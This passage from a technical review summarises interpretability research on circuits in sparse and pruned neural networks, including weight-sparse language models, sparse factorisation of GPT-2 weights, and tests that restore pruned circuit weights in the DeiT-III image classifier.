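### Models trained with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues' results on weight-sparse language models seem to show the opposite. Across 20 simple tasks in Python code, the circuits in these models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

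Some of the circuits were small enough to explain completely. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. One neuron detects the opening mark and another identifies its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A longer list should dilute this average, which suggests that the model might fail on longer lists. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit is better evidence about the full model when researchers can use it to predict a new mistake than when it only reproduces the model's usual answers. This result doesn't resolve Drori's objections to other circuits from the same method.

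The factor of 16 isn't directly comparable with Zhang's result, and the size of the contrast depends partly on the unit. Gao and colleagues count edges, which are non-zero weights between two nodes. By a similar count, Zhang's pruned circuits also shrank, to about a third and a ninth of their original size, though they lost no nodes. Gao and colleagues did make their comparison at equal ability, which is harder to achieve with fewer weights, and their worked examples are simple by any count.

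### Sparse factors of trained weights

Training a sparse model is expensive, needing 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an ordinary trained language model instead. They replace a weight matrix *W* by the product of two sparse matrices, chosen so that the outputs change as little as possible on typical inputs *h*:

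$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_h \lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A\rVert_0 + \lVert B\rVert_0 \le K$$

Here ‖·‖<sub>0</sub> counts the non-zero entries. The product adds new units between the layer's inputs and outputs. Column *i* of *A* connects unit *i* to a few inputs, and row *i* of *B* connects it to a few outputs. Yan and colleagues rank these units by a first-order score, keep the best ones, and replace the others with their averages.

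In GPT-2 Small and in models with up to 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits needed fewer edges than circuits from two methods that train new components. They also needed fewer edges than exact dense factorisations of the same matrix, whose factors contain no zeros. The comparison with dense factorisations favours sparse factors by construction. For a matrix with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, every unit of an exact dense factorisation has 3,840 edges, one for each input and output. If the sparse factors contain half as many non-zero entries as the original matrix and share them among 768 units, each unit has an average of 1,536 edges.

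Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with factorised versions. Errors built up across layers, and the model's loss on new text was 3.90. Finetuning the non-zero values reduced it to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from scratch with about the same number of non-zero weights. The factorised model used 20.6 million words and word fragments, less than 1% of the amount used for the model trained from scratch. On two tasks, the two models' circuits were similar in size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly reduced its performance or even improved it, so those circuits weren't necessary.

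These results show that sparse factors are a more compact description than several other replacements, but not that they give smaller circuits than the model's own neurons. A comparison with those neurons would be closer to Zhang's work.

### Why pruning might not simplify decisions

Zhang suggests that a network that is sparse during training can organise its computation around that sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights after dense training has already organised the computation. Neither magnitude nor Wanda scores reward a network for keeping its classes separate. Zhang also cites convolutional networks that other researchers trained to have clustered weights. These networks had smaller class circuits, though the clusters didn't specialise in particular classes.

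This is a hypothesis, and the evidence doesn't yet isolate the cause. Gao and colleagues studied small language models on two-way choices in code, while Zhang studied image classifiers that choose among 1,000 classes. Sparse factorisation also starts from a densely trained model, which makes a simple version of the hypothesis doubtful. Zhang points out that factorisation creates new units while pruning keeps the old ones, so the obstacle may be the old units rather than how the computation developed. A fairer test would be to train DeiT-III's architecture with sparse weights from the start, then extract circuits by the same method.

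### Restoring the removed weights

Zhang also used circuits to find out what the removed weights had done. The test has four steps:

1. Prune DeiT-III to 70% sparsity in a single cut, without retraining it.
2. For one class, measure how much the average log-probability of the right answer has fallen.
3. Restore pruned weights that connect two nodes in that class's circuit, as extracted from the original model. Leave the rest of the model pruned.
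4. Measure how much of the fall this reverses, then start again with the same number of weights from somewhere else.

Restoring the weights in a class's own circuit, about 4% of the weights in the transformer's blocks, undid 93% of the damage from pruning with Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, summed over the 100 classes. Restoring weights from other classes' circuits, from random sets of nodes, or from outside the circuit but with similar pruning scores undid at most 42%.

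The American alligator class lost the most accuracy, falling from 92% to 48% after pruning with Wanda. Restoring weights in its own circuit brought accuracy back to 92% and recovered 79% of the lost log-probability. Restoring weights in other classes' circuits recovered only 28% of the lost log-probability.

In a stricter comparison, Zhang restored equal numbers of weights from inside and outside the circuit, matched by layer and by range of pruning scores. With Wanda pruning, restoring the circuit's weights undid 94% of the damage, while restoring the others undid 8%. Restoring weights chosen by a direct score of their importance for a class worked better than the other controls but worse than restoring the circuits. For each pruning method, weights chosen by the best such score undid about two-thirds of the damage.

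A restored model could raise the probability of "alligator" just by giving that answer more often. Zhang checked for this using images of other classes. Restoring a class's circuit raised the share of these images that the model assigned to that class by only 0.1 points. Two scores based on gradients in the pruned model failed the same check, with increases of 60 to 88 points.

The restoration test is stronger evidence for the circuits than their fidelity alone. Zhang extracted them while replacing every other node's activations with averages, so a circuit might have worked only under those artificial conditions. In the restoration test, all the nodes stay on, and the circuit's weights still matter far more than others. The test doesn't show that every node in the circuit is necessary, or what any of them computes. Zhang also tested only circuits from the original models, so the result doesn't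 establish whether circuits extracted from pruned models are equally reliable.

### Uneven damage from pruning

The alligator is an extreme case of a more general problem, which Hooker and colleagues studied in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained 30 models per setting to separate real effects on classes from noise. According to Zhang's summary of this and later work, pruning harms some classes, groups and atypical images much more than others, so average accuracy can hide serious losses.

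Wanda's score suggests one way this could happen. It depends on the size of a weight's input over all the calibration images. Suppose one input is active only on alligators, and another is equally active on all 1,000 classes. With one calibration image per class, the first input's norm is about a thirtieth of the second's (1/√1,000). Wanda would remove the first input's weight first, however much the network needed it to recognize alligators. This can't be the whole explanation, because magnitude pruning ignores inputs and still harmed largely the same classes. At 90% sparsity, the correlation between the two methods' damage across classes was 0.81.

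Other researchers have looked for the cause in the original model. Zhang reports that Tran and colleagues (2022) linked the damage to the size of a class's gradients and its distance from the decision boundary, while Iofinova and colleagues (2023) linked it to the model's uncertainty. Zhang found that classes with larger circuits in the original model lost more accuracy at 90% sparsity, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The association weakened but remained positive after Zhang controlled for six known factors, including the three above.

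Differences in the share of weights removed don't fully explain why pruning harms classes with larger circuits more. Wanda removed a larger share from larger circuits, but magnitude pruning left nearly the same share of weights in every circuit, between 10.4% and 11.3%, and still harmed those classes more. Circuit size is of limited use for prediction, since adding it to the known factors clearly improved Zhang's predictions for new classes only with magnitude pruning.

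The damage to individual classes is hard to measure at moderate sparsity. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so one changed answer moves a class's accuracy by two points. In Zhang's experiments, finetuning without pruning already changed class accuracies, and the changes had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across classes. Pruning to 70% sparsity and finetuning added a change with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. At 90% sparsity, where the average class lost about 20 points, the differences between classes were much more reliable.

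Pruning can also remove weights that seem unnecessary when the network is intact but help it cope when other parts fail. The fragility already described in the 70%-sparse DeiT-III was far worse at 90% sparsity, where replacing a random 10% of nodes with their averages left only 1 to 2% of the accuracy. In DeiT-B, the same test left 58% of the accuracy in the original network, 35% at 70% sparsity and 7% at 90%.
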